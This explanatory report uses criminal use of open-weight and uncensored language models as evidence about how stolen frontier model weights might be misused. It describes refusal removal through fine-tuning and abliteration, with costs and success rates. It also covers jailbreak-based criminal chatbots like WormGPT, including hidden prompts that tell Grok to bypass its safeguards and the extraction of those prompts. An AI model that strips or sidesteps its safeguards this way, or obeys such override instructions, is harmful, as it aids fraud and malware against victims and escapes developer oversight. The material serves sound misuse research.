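# Criminal use of open-weight and uncensored language models as evidence about stolen frontier models

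## Open, uncensored and stolen models, and the argument that links them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including working code, using patterns it learned in training. Those patterns are stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Small actors, meaning criminals, extremists and others without a state's resources, can download a published model, remove its safeguards and run it on machines the developer cannot monitor. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, could do the same with a stronger system.

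The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model as of December 2025. The misuse of published models is therefore the closest available evidence of how stolen ones would be misused, and the question is how far that evidence applies.

### What a developer gives up when the weights get out

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of files, the model's weights, which can be copied like any other files. Developers choose how much access to give people outside the company. Some give none. Others let customers use the model through a chat application, send it requests from their own software, or pay the company to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on selected examples. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, and the model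 is called closed. A model is open-weight if the developer posts its weights for download. Many people call such models open source, usually wrongly, because the training data and training code tend to stay private. The difference matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and alter it.

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches accounts for patterns of abuse. If the developer discovers misuse, it can update the filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor how people use the model, or shut the system down entirely (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A developer can also withdraw access in response to a government's security concerns. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology,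 gives the example of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, to which the company could withdraw access when a government saw a security concern (2026, *Guardrails Under Test*).

Publishing the weights ends all of this except the trained refusals, which are part of the files. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer decide who has access, observe what people do with the model, roll back a bad release or trace a particular misuse to its source. They say this even though one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes weights itself. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved the files still has them.

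Some users of open-weight models can still be monitored, because they rent the model from an inference provider, a company that runs it on its own computers. The largest models need a lot of hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

### How people remove refusals

A model that refuses to explain something harmful may still be able to explain it. Developers train a model to refuse after it has acquired its other abilities, and anyone with the weights can produce an uncensored model by undoing that training, with little effect on those other abilities.

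The older method is to train the model further on a few harmful requests paired with compliant answers, after which it also complies with requests outside that set. Hadley cites one experiment that removed a commercial model's safety behaviour through paid fine-tuning, using ten examples and a few dollars. Another cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters (weights, the usual measure of size) to roughly one per cent, on a single graphics card and for under $200. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports training several open models on ten harmful examples. Attacks on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then succeeded between 72 and 79 per cent of the time.

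Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that resists fine-tuning, but so far this has not worked well. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such protections. Leaving the harmful material out of the training data looks more promising. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues cites a finding that this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

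Abliteration, the newer method, edits a model's weights directly, without retraining, and relies on a discovery about how models refuse requests. As a model reads a request, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the difference in these numbers between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. They ran 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group of instructions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.

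To test whether the direction causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues both removed it and added it. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed from their activations. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The removal can also be made permanent by changing the weights so that the model can no longer represent the direction. This cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and required no examples of harmful answers.

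It is less clear how widely the finding applies. Arditi and colleagues warned that it might not hold for larger models or for the leading closed ones, which are the ones a thief would want. Hadley reports that researchers have since demonstrated targeted removal of refusal on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, but adds that at frontier scale the process is uncertain and can damage the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 categories of refusal correspond to distinct directions rather than a single one, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect.

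Some newer models resist this kind of editing better than older ones. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, took five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release, made 42 edited versions using several methods, and tested them on 972 harmful prompts. The original models refused about 80 per cent of the prompts and the edited ones about 32 per cent. With edits of the kind that Arditi and colleagues introduced, the newer release in each pair kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one and 37 points more. These figures understate what a determined person can do, because Young limited both the search for a good edit and how much it could disturb the model. Eight uncensored versions already posted online by other people refused only about 6 per cent.

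### What removal costs, and what it does not add

Edited models lose little quality on ordinary tests. Arditi and colleagues found that the edit moved Llama-3 70B's score from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. There, the largest model of each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points. The average change across five tests in Young's 42 edited models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, but some individual scores fell much further. One method lowered a model's score on a coding test by 13 points, and a variant that Young ran as a control lowered another model's by 53.

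Benchmarks may also miss some of the damage abliteration does. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave original and abliterated models a decision task that contained nothing to refuse, and the originals answered all 10,800 times. The abliterated versions made more optimistic decisions in both model families tested, while their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. A fraudster who wants a fluent email would probably never notice these changes, but someone relying on the model's judgement through a long technical project might.

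Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. An uncensored model that agrees to everything but answers badly gives little uplift, meaning it adds little to a person's ability to do harm beyond the best alternative that person already has.

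### Why a jailbreak is something else

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. It does not change the weights, so it also works on closed models. There, however, the developer can monitor use and respond by adjusting a filter or closing the account, and the user must then find new wording. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. An uncensored model spares its user this effort, because one person's work benefits everyone who receives a copy.

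Jailbreak prompts and abliteration can have similar effects inside a model. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a meaningless string to a harmful request suppressed the same internal direction that abliteration erases. The string has this effect only on the request that contains it.

A criminal who jailbreaks a closed model is still using a service that its developer can monitor and cut off, while someone who stole a model's weights would not face that limit. Dark AI services, which are chatbots sold to criminals as having no restrictions, could in principle run on either a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. The difference is essential when using these services as evidence about stolen models, because only those running on open-weight models resemble that case.

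### The proxy argument

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that a person bent on misuse can call on a weaker open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger closed model with them. Theft would remove the need to choose. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects that attackers could fine-tune away the safety measures of a stolen model, which is just what downloaders already do. From this likeness one can build an argument that treats open-weight models as a stand-in, or proxy, for stolen ones:

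1. Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model holds them without the developer's oversight and can try to remove the refusals.
2. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in the same position.
3. Small actors have been free to download such models, so what they have done with them shows what small actors do in that position.
4. Their record therefore predicts what small actors would do with stolen frontier weights.

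The third step treats each release as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can still use to compare before with after, or affected groups with unaffected ones. Özcan comes close to this idea in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warning that each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Heavy damage from published weights would suggest that stolen weights would bring more, while little recorded damage would suggest that small actors are not the thieves to worry about most. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against the second inference because the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Critics can also point out that a thief might have capabilities that no downloader has yet had, because open-weight models take time to match closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier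 on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts this capability lag at a few months.

### What the record could reveal

Intent, skill and harm done are separate matters, and evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of another. Intent is whether small actors want a model for harmful ends, and which ends, since wanting to write scam messages is weak evidence of wanting to build weapons. Skill is the ability to get a suitable model running and turn its answers into something that works. This takes more than technical knowledge; Zhang's profile of a threat actor also includes knowledge of the field in question, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Harm done is what victims suffered, and only the part the model added counts for the proxy argument. A forum full of requests for uncensored models is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether anyone there could use one, or whether the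 victims of those who did would have been better off without it.

Someone who downloads an open model can run it privately, as a thief could run a stolen one, and this hides much of what they do. A company running a closed model can search its own logs for abuse, but nobody keeps such logs for a copy on a private machine. Investigators therefore have to rely on other evidence, and each kind is incomplete. Arrests and prosecutions are, in Hadley's words, "a lagging indicator", because they reflect conduct from months or years before. They also cover only the cases that reached a charge. Laboratory tests can show what a model could do before anyone misuses it, but they don't measure the people who might use it.

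| Kind of evidence | What investigators can see | What escapes them | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of dark AI services | Which model runs behind the product | What buyers do with it | Sellers' skill |
| Studies of underground forums | What members ask for, try and complain about | Silent users; whether boasts are true | Intent, skill |
| Counts of uncensored models and related software | Supply and downloads | Who downloads, and why | Opportunity; intent only weakly |
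| Traces in attacks and on exposed servers | Open-weight models in actual use | Use that leaves no trace | Skill, harm |
| Records of terrorist and extremist use | Particular people and their plans | Undetected plots; recent conduct | Intent, harm |
| Tests of ability and running cost | What a model can do, and at what price | Whether anyone tries | Skill required |
| Comparisons before and after strong weights got out | Changes in misuse | Which other changes played a part | Harm |

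## Inspections of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT

Sellers of dark AI services rarely disclose which model they use. Investigators have identified the model by buying access and questioning the chatbot, by monitoring the data it sends and receives, and occasionally by reading the seller's code. The model matters because only services that run on open-weight models resemble the use of stolen weights.

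### The first WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum where people trade hacking tools. The seller, who went by "Last", promoted it as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". The developer told Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, that it used GPT-J 6B, a model published by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters and dates from before developers routinely trained models to refuse requests, so there was little refusal training to remove. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), a security company's history of the product, quotes a forum thread in which the developer also claimed to have trained the model further on material about malware, but there is no evidence for this beyond the developer's word.

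A WormGPT subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000, according to Simonovich (2025) in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". More than a hundred news outlets covered WormGPT.

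The developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer whom Krebs on Security traced through old forum accounts, made more modest claims. He said that about 200 customers had paid and that WormGPT differed from other uncensored models, or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, only in having a large dataset. He had also begun to block some subjects, including financial crime and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Meanwhile, "Last" was still promising forum members malware that most antivirus programs would miss. WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the Krebs article appeared, and its makers blamed the publicity. The next day, another seller was offering Evil-GPT for $10 as the best replacement.

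The best figures on WormGPT's income come from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024). *Malla* found 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses used by the seller between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and valued them at $28,325. That is probably more than twice the true amount. The payments came to 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which were worth about $10,000 to $12,000 when a bitcoin sold for roughly $25,000 to $30,000 and an ether for $1,500 to $1,900. The paper's dollar amounts, $26,783 for the bitcoin and $1,542 for the ether, appear to be the price of one whole coin of each. The lower total also fits WormGPT's prices better, because the average ether payment would then be $63 to $80, about the price of a month's subscription, rather than $27.

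Some of that money probably bought nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers reported the same on forums. Payments also continued for five weeks after the announced closure.

### The Malla study of 2023

*Malla*, short for "malicious LLM applications", is the most systematic study of these products. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found advertisements for 14 services. They added 198 free chatbots, which they call projects, from Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can build a chatbot on an existing model. A chatbot counted as a project if its visible text suggested malicious purposes and it gave at least one usable answer when the team sent it a malicious request three times. All 212 services and projects date from 2023, so the results describe models that are now several generations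 old.

The team obtained nine of the 14 services, buying seven and getting free copies of two. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

Lin and colleagues read source code, hosting pages and network traffic to find out which models the services ran on. For three services that remained uncertain, they trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers, using 15,114 responses from six candidate models. Its precision and recall were both 0.87. In total, the team identified eight underlying models. Six were closed, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 projects. The two open-weight models were an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2, which powered the service FreedomGPT, and a role-play model derived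 from an earlier Llama, which powered two projects. Only three of the 212 products, or 1.4 per cent, therefore demonstrably ran on weights that anyone could download.

The paper calls any model uncensored if it answers harmful requests freely, so the term also covers two older closed models from OpenAI, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. When OpenAI retired them on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. FreedomGPT was still running in March 2024, as were three services that used jailbreaks. Meta could not have retired the model behind FreedomGPT in the same way.

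Lin and colleagues then tested the nine services on 31 malicious requests taken from the sellers' own advertisements, making each request three times. They checked whether code compiled into a program, whether emails were readable and got past a spam filter, and whether fake login pages worked in a browser.

| Service (2023) | Underlying model | Price | Code that compiled | Readable emails that passed the spam filter | Web pages that worked |
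|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5, closed | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003, closed | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003, closed | $10 | 57% | 27% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002, closed | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5, closed | $120 a month | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | Uncensored Llama 2, open-weight | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
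| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5, closed | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price was a poor indicator of quality, and the only service running on an open-weight model was among the weaker ones. Antivirus programs missed nearly all the code that compiled. Two security professionals read 30 of the undetected samples and judged 26 to be malicious, so the services produced real malware, though most of it was simple.

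The chatbots did much worse when a task required precision. Lin and colleagues asked them for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software, and set up a copy to test the programs on. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven exploits did work on a training site with deliberately easy weaknesses, and all seven came from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which ran on closed models.

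In the phishing test, Lin and colleagues showed 83 people a mix of legitimate emails, phishing emails from the chatbots, and phishing emails that criminals had sent before GPT-3.5 existed. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' emails as phishing but only 69 per cent of the older ones. For phishing websites, the figures were 73 and 58 per cent. A criminal who switched to one of these services would have produced less convincing phishing material, though perhaps more quickly. The test left out sender addresses and web links, which often reveal phishing.

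Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had used the services in real attacks. They compared their samples with past malware reports, 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and found no match. This is weak evidence that the services went unused, since a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice and the email collection was small.

### New services under old names

After 2023, WormGPT became a brand that anyone could use. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two chatbots that sellers offered as WormGPT on BreachForums, another criminal forum. One had gone on sale in October 2024 and had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. The other appeared in February 2025.

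Both sellers used a system prompt, a hidden instruction that the model reads along with the customer's messages. Simonovich used jailbreaks to make the chatbots reveal these prompts. Output from the February 2025 chatbot named Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the chatbot's system prompt instructed Grok to bypass its own safeguards. A few days later Simonovich extracted a second version, in which the seller had added an order to keep the prompt secret.

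The older chatbot's hidden instruction was not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot also gave technical details that match it. Those details are weak evidence on their own, because models often misreport what they are. The hidden instruction is stronger evidence, because a seller is unlikely to mention Mixtral there without using it. Simonovich is highly confident that the chatbot was built on Mixtral.

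In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich suggests that xAI could search for such jailbreak instructions and cut off the seller, though the seller might return with new wording. Mistral AI could not do this if the Mixtral seller ran the model on private machines, which is not certain. SOCRadar's history describes both services as jailbreak instructions added to legitimate commercial interfaces, without any new training. Simonovich thinks the Mixtral service probably had extra training on criminal material. If SOCRadar is right, the seller was renting Mixtral from a provider that could have closed the account.

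Other inspections found the same two approaches. ThreatDown, another security company, traced a service called Kriminal to Grok, although Kriminal's operators denied using a jailbreak, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Kriminal cost $12.99 to $99 and advertised more than 2,300 active users, which its operators could have made up. Cato Networks found that Nytheon AI combined several legitimate models and gave them one long hidden instruction to ignore content policies, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*.

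Investigators have not always been able to identify the model behind a criminal chatbot. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a product it calls WormGPT 4, whose sales campaign began in September 2025. The product cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. When Unit 42 asked for ransomware that would lock PDF files, the chatbot wrote a working script and a ransom note. The sellers would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained their own model.

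Unit 42 also tested KawaiiGPT, a free program that took its researchers less than five minutes to set up. It wrote phishing emails, ransom notes and simple scripts for moving through a network and stealing emails. Its maker claimed over 500 registered users and said it was a custom-built model, but mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude" in a progress report on Telegram. This suggests that at least some requests may have gone to closed models.

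In April 2026 SOCRadar bought access to another WormGPT from a public website. It paid in cryptocurrency and had a working Telegram chatbot within an hour. The chatbot wrote a program to record keystrokes, of a kind that SOCRadar says is easy to find online, and a working imitation of Google's login page. Its ransomware barely worked. SOCRadar called the experience "mediocre at best" but thought the product could still help a beginner. Customers also risked exposure, because two months earlier someone had posted what they claimed were the emails and payment records of more than 19,000 users of one WormGPT site.

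Luciferus is the most recent of these services to be inspected in detail. The security company Sophos found it on Exploit, a criminal forum, on 24 August 2026, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports the findings. The seller claimed to have their own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos could not confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The forum advertisement listed prices of $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the seller's website listed prices of $22 to $47.14. Sophos made one test request, for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and received source code that it did not run.

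Luciferus has cheaper rivals, such as MessiahGPT, which started at $8 a month after 50 free requests, according to the security company Trellix's review of the first half of 2026. Trellix could not establish where the model came from. SecurityLab's *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (2026) reports that Trellix also found criminals buying stolen login sessions for Anthropic's closed model Claude, at prices that depended on the subscription and the remaining allowance. Some criminals are evidently still willing to pay for a closed model when they could download an open one.

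### The leaked source code

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, analysed the leaked source code of a dark AI service. The code gave it better evidence of what ran behind the service than an outsider can get by questioning a chatbot. It published the analysis in December 2026 with the AI Talent Hub of ITMO University in St Petersburg, as part of a report called *AI and Cybersecurity 2027*.

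The code contained an open model from Mistral AI and a hidden instruction to play an AI without restrictions. The model drew its answers from publicly available articles about cybersecurity. SecurityLab's *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* ("Hackers fell for a scam too", 2026) adds that two advertised features did not exist: automatic scanning of a target's network for openings, and generation of viruses that keep changing their code to avoid detection.

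The company's own summary, SecurityLab's *ИИ в кибербезе*, reports that more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200, or just under 5 per cent, had bought access. It does not give the service's income, but such services charged between $60 and $700. If this one did too and each buyer paid once, the seller took in roughly $12,000 to $140,000. Renewals would raise the total. If most buyers chose a cheap plan, the total would be near the lower end, close to what the first WormGPT's two addresses received.

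This seller had the weights of a capable model and could have altered them or built real tools around them, but instead wrote an instruction, added some articles and invented the rest. About 200 people paid for something they could largely have set up for free. They clearly wanted criminal help, but either did not know that free models existed or could not run one.

One leak cannot represent the whole market, and a seller who let the source code leak may be less competent than most. Still, the figures help in interpreting other services' claims, because Telegram members and registered users are not necessarily paying customers. If the 7,500 members of the Mixtral service's channel had paid at the leaked service's rate, it would have had about 375 customers. At that rate, WormGPT 4 would have had fewer than 30.

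### What security companies gain from alarm

Apart from Lin and colleagues, who work at a university, almost everyone who has inspected these services sells protection against cyberattacks. Cato Networks ended its report with advice to use Cato products, and SOCRadar ended its history by promoting its own AI agents. Their conclusions deserve more suspicion than their observations, because prices, hidden instructions and screenshots are hard to invent and easy for competitors to check. Unit 42, for example, calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT "a new baseline for digital risk" and concludes that attackers are actively using such models. It presents prices, some membership figures and the results of its own test requests, but no attack that involved either product.

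These companies also rarely compare the chatbots with other tools. A working script shows that a chatbot can write one, but not that it helped the buyer more than a search engine or an ordinary chatbot would have. SOCRadar did note that the keystroke recorder from its test was easy to find online. Lin and colleagues compared the services' phishing with older phishing and found that the services did worse.

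A company's findings are more credible when they go against its commercial interest. A firm that sells protection gains little from reporting that a notorious product was mediocre or, as Positive Technologies reported, that criminals had paid for a fake. Forum members, who had no security products to sell, had been calling many of these services cash grabs since 2023.

### Which services resemble stolen weights

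*Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, by the technology company Cisco's research group Talos, sorts the models criminals use into uncensored models, models designed by criminals, and legitimate models that criminals jailbreak. For the proxy argument, it is more useful to ask which model each service runs on, because "designed by criminals" is often just the seller's claim.

| What lies underneath | Examples | Evidence about open weights? |
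|---|---|---|
| Altered open-weight model | FreedomGPT; the first WormGPT, if the developer's account is true; possibly Luciferus | Yes, the closest match to a thief who removes refusals |
| Open-weight model with a hidden instruction | The Mixtral WormGPT; the leaked Mistral service; Nytheon AI | Yes, but weaker if the seller rents the model |
| Closed model, usually jailbroken | The Grok WormGPT; Kriminal; EscapeGPT; XXXGPT | No, since the developer can cut it off |
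| Nothing delivered | FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, when Lin and colleagues paid for them | No, only evidence of what buyers wanted |
| Unknown | WormGPT 4; KawaiiGPT; MessiahGPT | Not until someone identifies the model |

The categories can overlap, since the leaked service ran on an open model and also defrauded its customers.

Open-weight models seem to have become more common in these products. Of the seven services whose model Lin and colleagues identified in 2023, one used an open-weight model. Of the six later services with an identified or suspected model, four did, counting Luciferus. Investigators chose those six because they were new or notorious, so these numbers cannot establish a trend. A shift would still make sense, because open models have improved and a seller who depends on a closed model can lose the whole business when the model's developer intervenes.

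Sellers of the services that do count made very little use of what they had. None of the inspections found a seller who had clearly turned open weights into a tool for difficult attacks. Most offered a chat window that wrote scam emails and simple malware. This is better evidence of the sellers' skill and what buyers wanted than of what a stronger model would make possible. GPT-J and the open models of 2023 could not have supported a difficult attack no matter who ran them, and a better model might require less skill from its user.

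Inspections of dark AI services probably also miss the most capable users. Someone who can run an open-weight model at home has no reason to pay a stranger for access, and SOCRadar believes the more important shift is towards this private use, which requires no subscription and leaves no trace with a seller. The inspections mostly cover people who could not or would not run a model themselves, and someone able to run stolen frontier weights is unlikely to be among them.

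## Studies of what criminals say on underground forums

People who run models privately may still ask for help or boast on forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most extensive study of such posts. The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, first published their results in March 2026 and later added material up to 10 July. They found plenty of interest in AI, but AI had done little to change crime.

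### How the researchers chose what to read

The study uses CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Anyone can join these forums. Some are about hacking in general, others about stolen accounts, cheating in video games, search-engine fraud or romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread whenever a post matched. This gave them 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Many of these have little to do with AI, since "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words.

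The researchers then used software that groups similar texts. It produced 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Those 11 never had more than 100 threads a month. That is an undercount, because the software left many threads without a topic. In a test on six boards devoted to AI, it assigned no topic to 43.7 per cent of threads.

The researchers drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates to read closely, and another 300 spread across the topics. They also had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding or hacking, which added 2,603. Two of the researchers read these 3,203 threads and sorted what people said into themes, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

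About 80 per cent of the threads the language model chose were relevant, but its finer labels were nearly always wrong. It labelled 106 threads as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, which would have been direct evidence of uplift, but the researchers had to discard the label. They also warn that the chosen threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because nearly all were about coding, while other uses were far more common in the random samples.

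The enlarged collection has 175,290 threads, but the researchers closely read only 575 for the 2026 update, and the language model had chosen 548 of those. Their findings about 2026 therefore depend almost entirely on the kind of sample they had found to be skewed towards coding.

Over the whole period, forum members named ChatGPT more than any other product. WormGPT never appeared in more than 25 threads at a time, and talk of dark AI services declined from early 2024. Discussion of coding assistants and of losing work to AI grew during 2025, and mentions of Claude rose sharply in early 2026. Hughes and colleagues tracked the product names WormGPT, ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They did not track DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen, so their charts cannot show whether interest in open-weight models grew.

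### Why criminals are slow to adopt new technology

Hughes and colleagues explain the lack of disruption mainly by how cybercrime makes money. Most of it requires little technical skill. People who wrote attack tools found that they earned more by running the tools for customers, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can pay for the attack without running the software themselves. Others copy scripts, fake websites and fraud instructions that circulate on the forums, often for free. A beginner who considers asking a chatbot for malware can instead use a ready-made script that already works.

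Cybercriminals also do little research. New kinds of attack mostly come from universities, security companies and governments, which have the money and the specialists. Criminals are better at adapting mature technology and finding ways to profit from it. Hughes and colleagues compare their ventures to start-ups, but with no outside investors, no protection from predatory competitors, and police trying to close them down. Legitimate technology companies hire away some of the skilled people. Few experiments survive long enough to grow, and a method that works soon attracts so many imitators that it stops being profitable.

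Beginners learn from other people. They join forums as much for company and belonging as for instruction, and many resent replies written by chatbots. Hughes and colleagues therefore think others have overstated the role of uncensored chatbots in teaching hacking.

The researchers describe two possible futures. The high scenario is named the Stand-Alone Complex, after a science-fiction series. In it, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) come in a package that does the work of a criminal gang. One person could then run an operation that now takes several groups, though people would still have to maintain it, and rival gangs would compete harder for servers and infected computers. The low scenario is "vibercrime", from "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to a model in plain language. In this scenario, skilled criminals work somewhat faster and beginners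 produce a glut of fragile tools, but the business of crime stays much the same. So far, the researchers see elements of both, in a more mundane form.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe accepts that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but argues that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If so, an agent could help with programming and also take over the tedious administration that was the main obstacle.

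### Where AI changed crime and where it did not

Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software flaw, improve what malware does, or make remote-control malware harder to detect. One member posted a method for using DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, to help disguise malware. A more experienced member replied that security analysts would have very little work to do if people made the next generation of malware this way.

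The members who did benefit could usually program already. One had tried ten scripts for sorting emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others said that a person has to understand code to notice a model's mistakes, or even to ask for the right thing. Much of this work was for legitimate jobs or hobbies, and a mainstream chatbot will do it without a jailbreak. Many members asked for free access to dark AI services or speculated about them in long threads, but hardly anyone described using one successfully.

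Much of the software behind a criminal business is ordinary, and closed models already help write it. This limits what an uncensored model could add.

The changes were greater in schemes that already depended on automation and high volume. People who fill websites with text to earn advertising money use AI to produce more text, partly because Google's AI summaries have reduced their traffic. Operators of fake social media accounts use it to vary their posts, which makes patterns harder for platforms to spot. Both groups still do a lot of work by hand to avoid bans.

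Romance scammers, and people who sell sexual chats while posing as someone else, use AI to produce messages, pictures and voices. In early 2025 one seller described answering customers in a cloned voice and using a computer-generated face on video calls with those who wanted proof. But forum members complained that AI was hurting business because potential victims had become more suspicious and some had turned to chatbots for companionship instead. One member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more.

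From January 2026 the researchers saw forum members adopt Claude for coding on a large scale, as programmers elsewhere were doing. Beginners complained that they could not get useful results, and some people announced finished projects but could not make money from them. Members also used AI agents, mostly for routine administration and running fake accounts. The update's sample is skewed, so it is hard to say how common any of this was.

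*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found that AI terms were rare on another forum, Dread, which people reach through the anonymity network Tor. Of 373,024 posts and comments made on nine fraud-related boards from 2018 to January 2026, only 1,102, or 0.3 per cent, contained an AI term. The hacking board accounted for 682 of these, the board about money laundering for five and the board about banks for three. The paper says that AI "saturates" the boards where people exchange knowledge, which is a strong word given that only 1.04 per cent of the hacking board's content contained an AI term. The search terms included Llama but not DeepSeek, Qwen or Mistral, so the count probably missed some of the talk about open models.

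### Whether safeguards hold criminals back

In the first years after ChatGPT's release, forum members found jailbreaks for mainstream models fairly easily. From late 2024, according to Hughes and colleagues, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually failed within days or a week. Many turned to jailbreaks for open models run on their own machines, which keep working because nobody updates the model, but they found those models slower, demanding on hardware and far less useful. By 2026 the jailbreaks for closed models had become elaborate.

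In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real person, and such services seemed popular. Customers would have had little reason to pay if they could easily make the pictures themselves. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work even when a determined person can get around them, because the extra cost and effort prevent others from building a business on the model. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work.

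The evidence is indirect, since nobody compared crime with and without the safeguards. Complaints also come from people whose jailbreaks have failed. Someone with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet, because the developer may block it once it becomes public.

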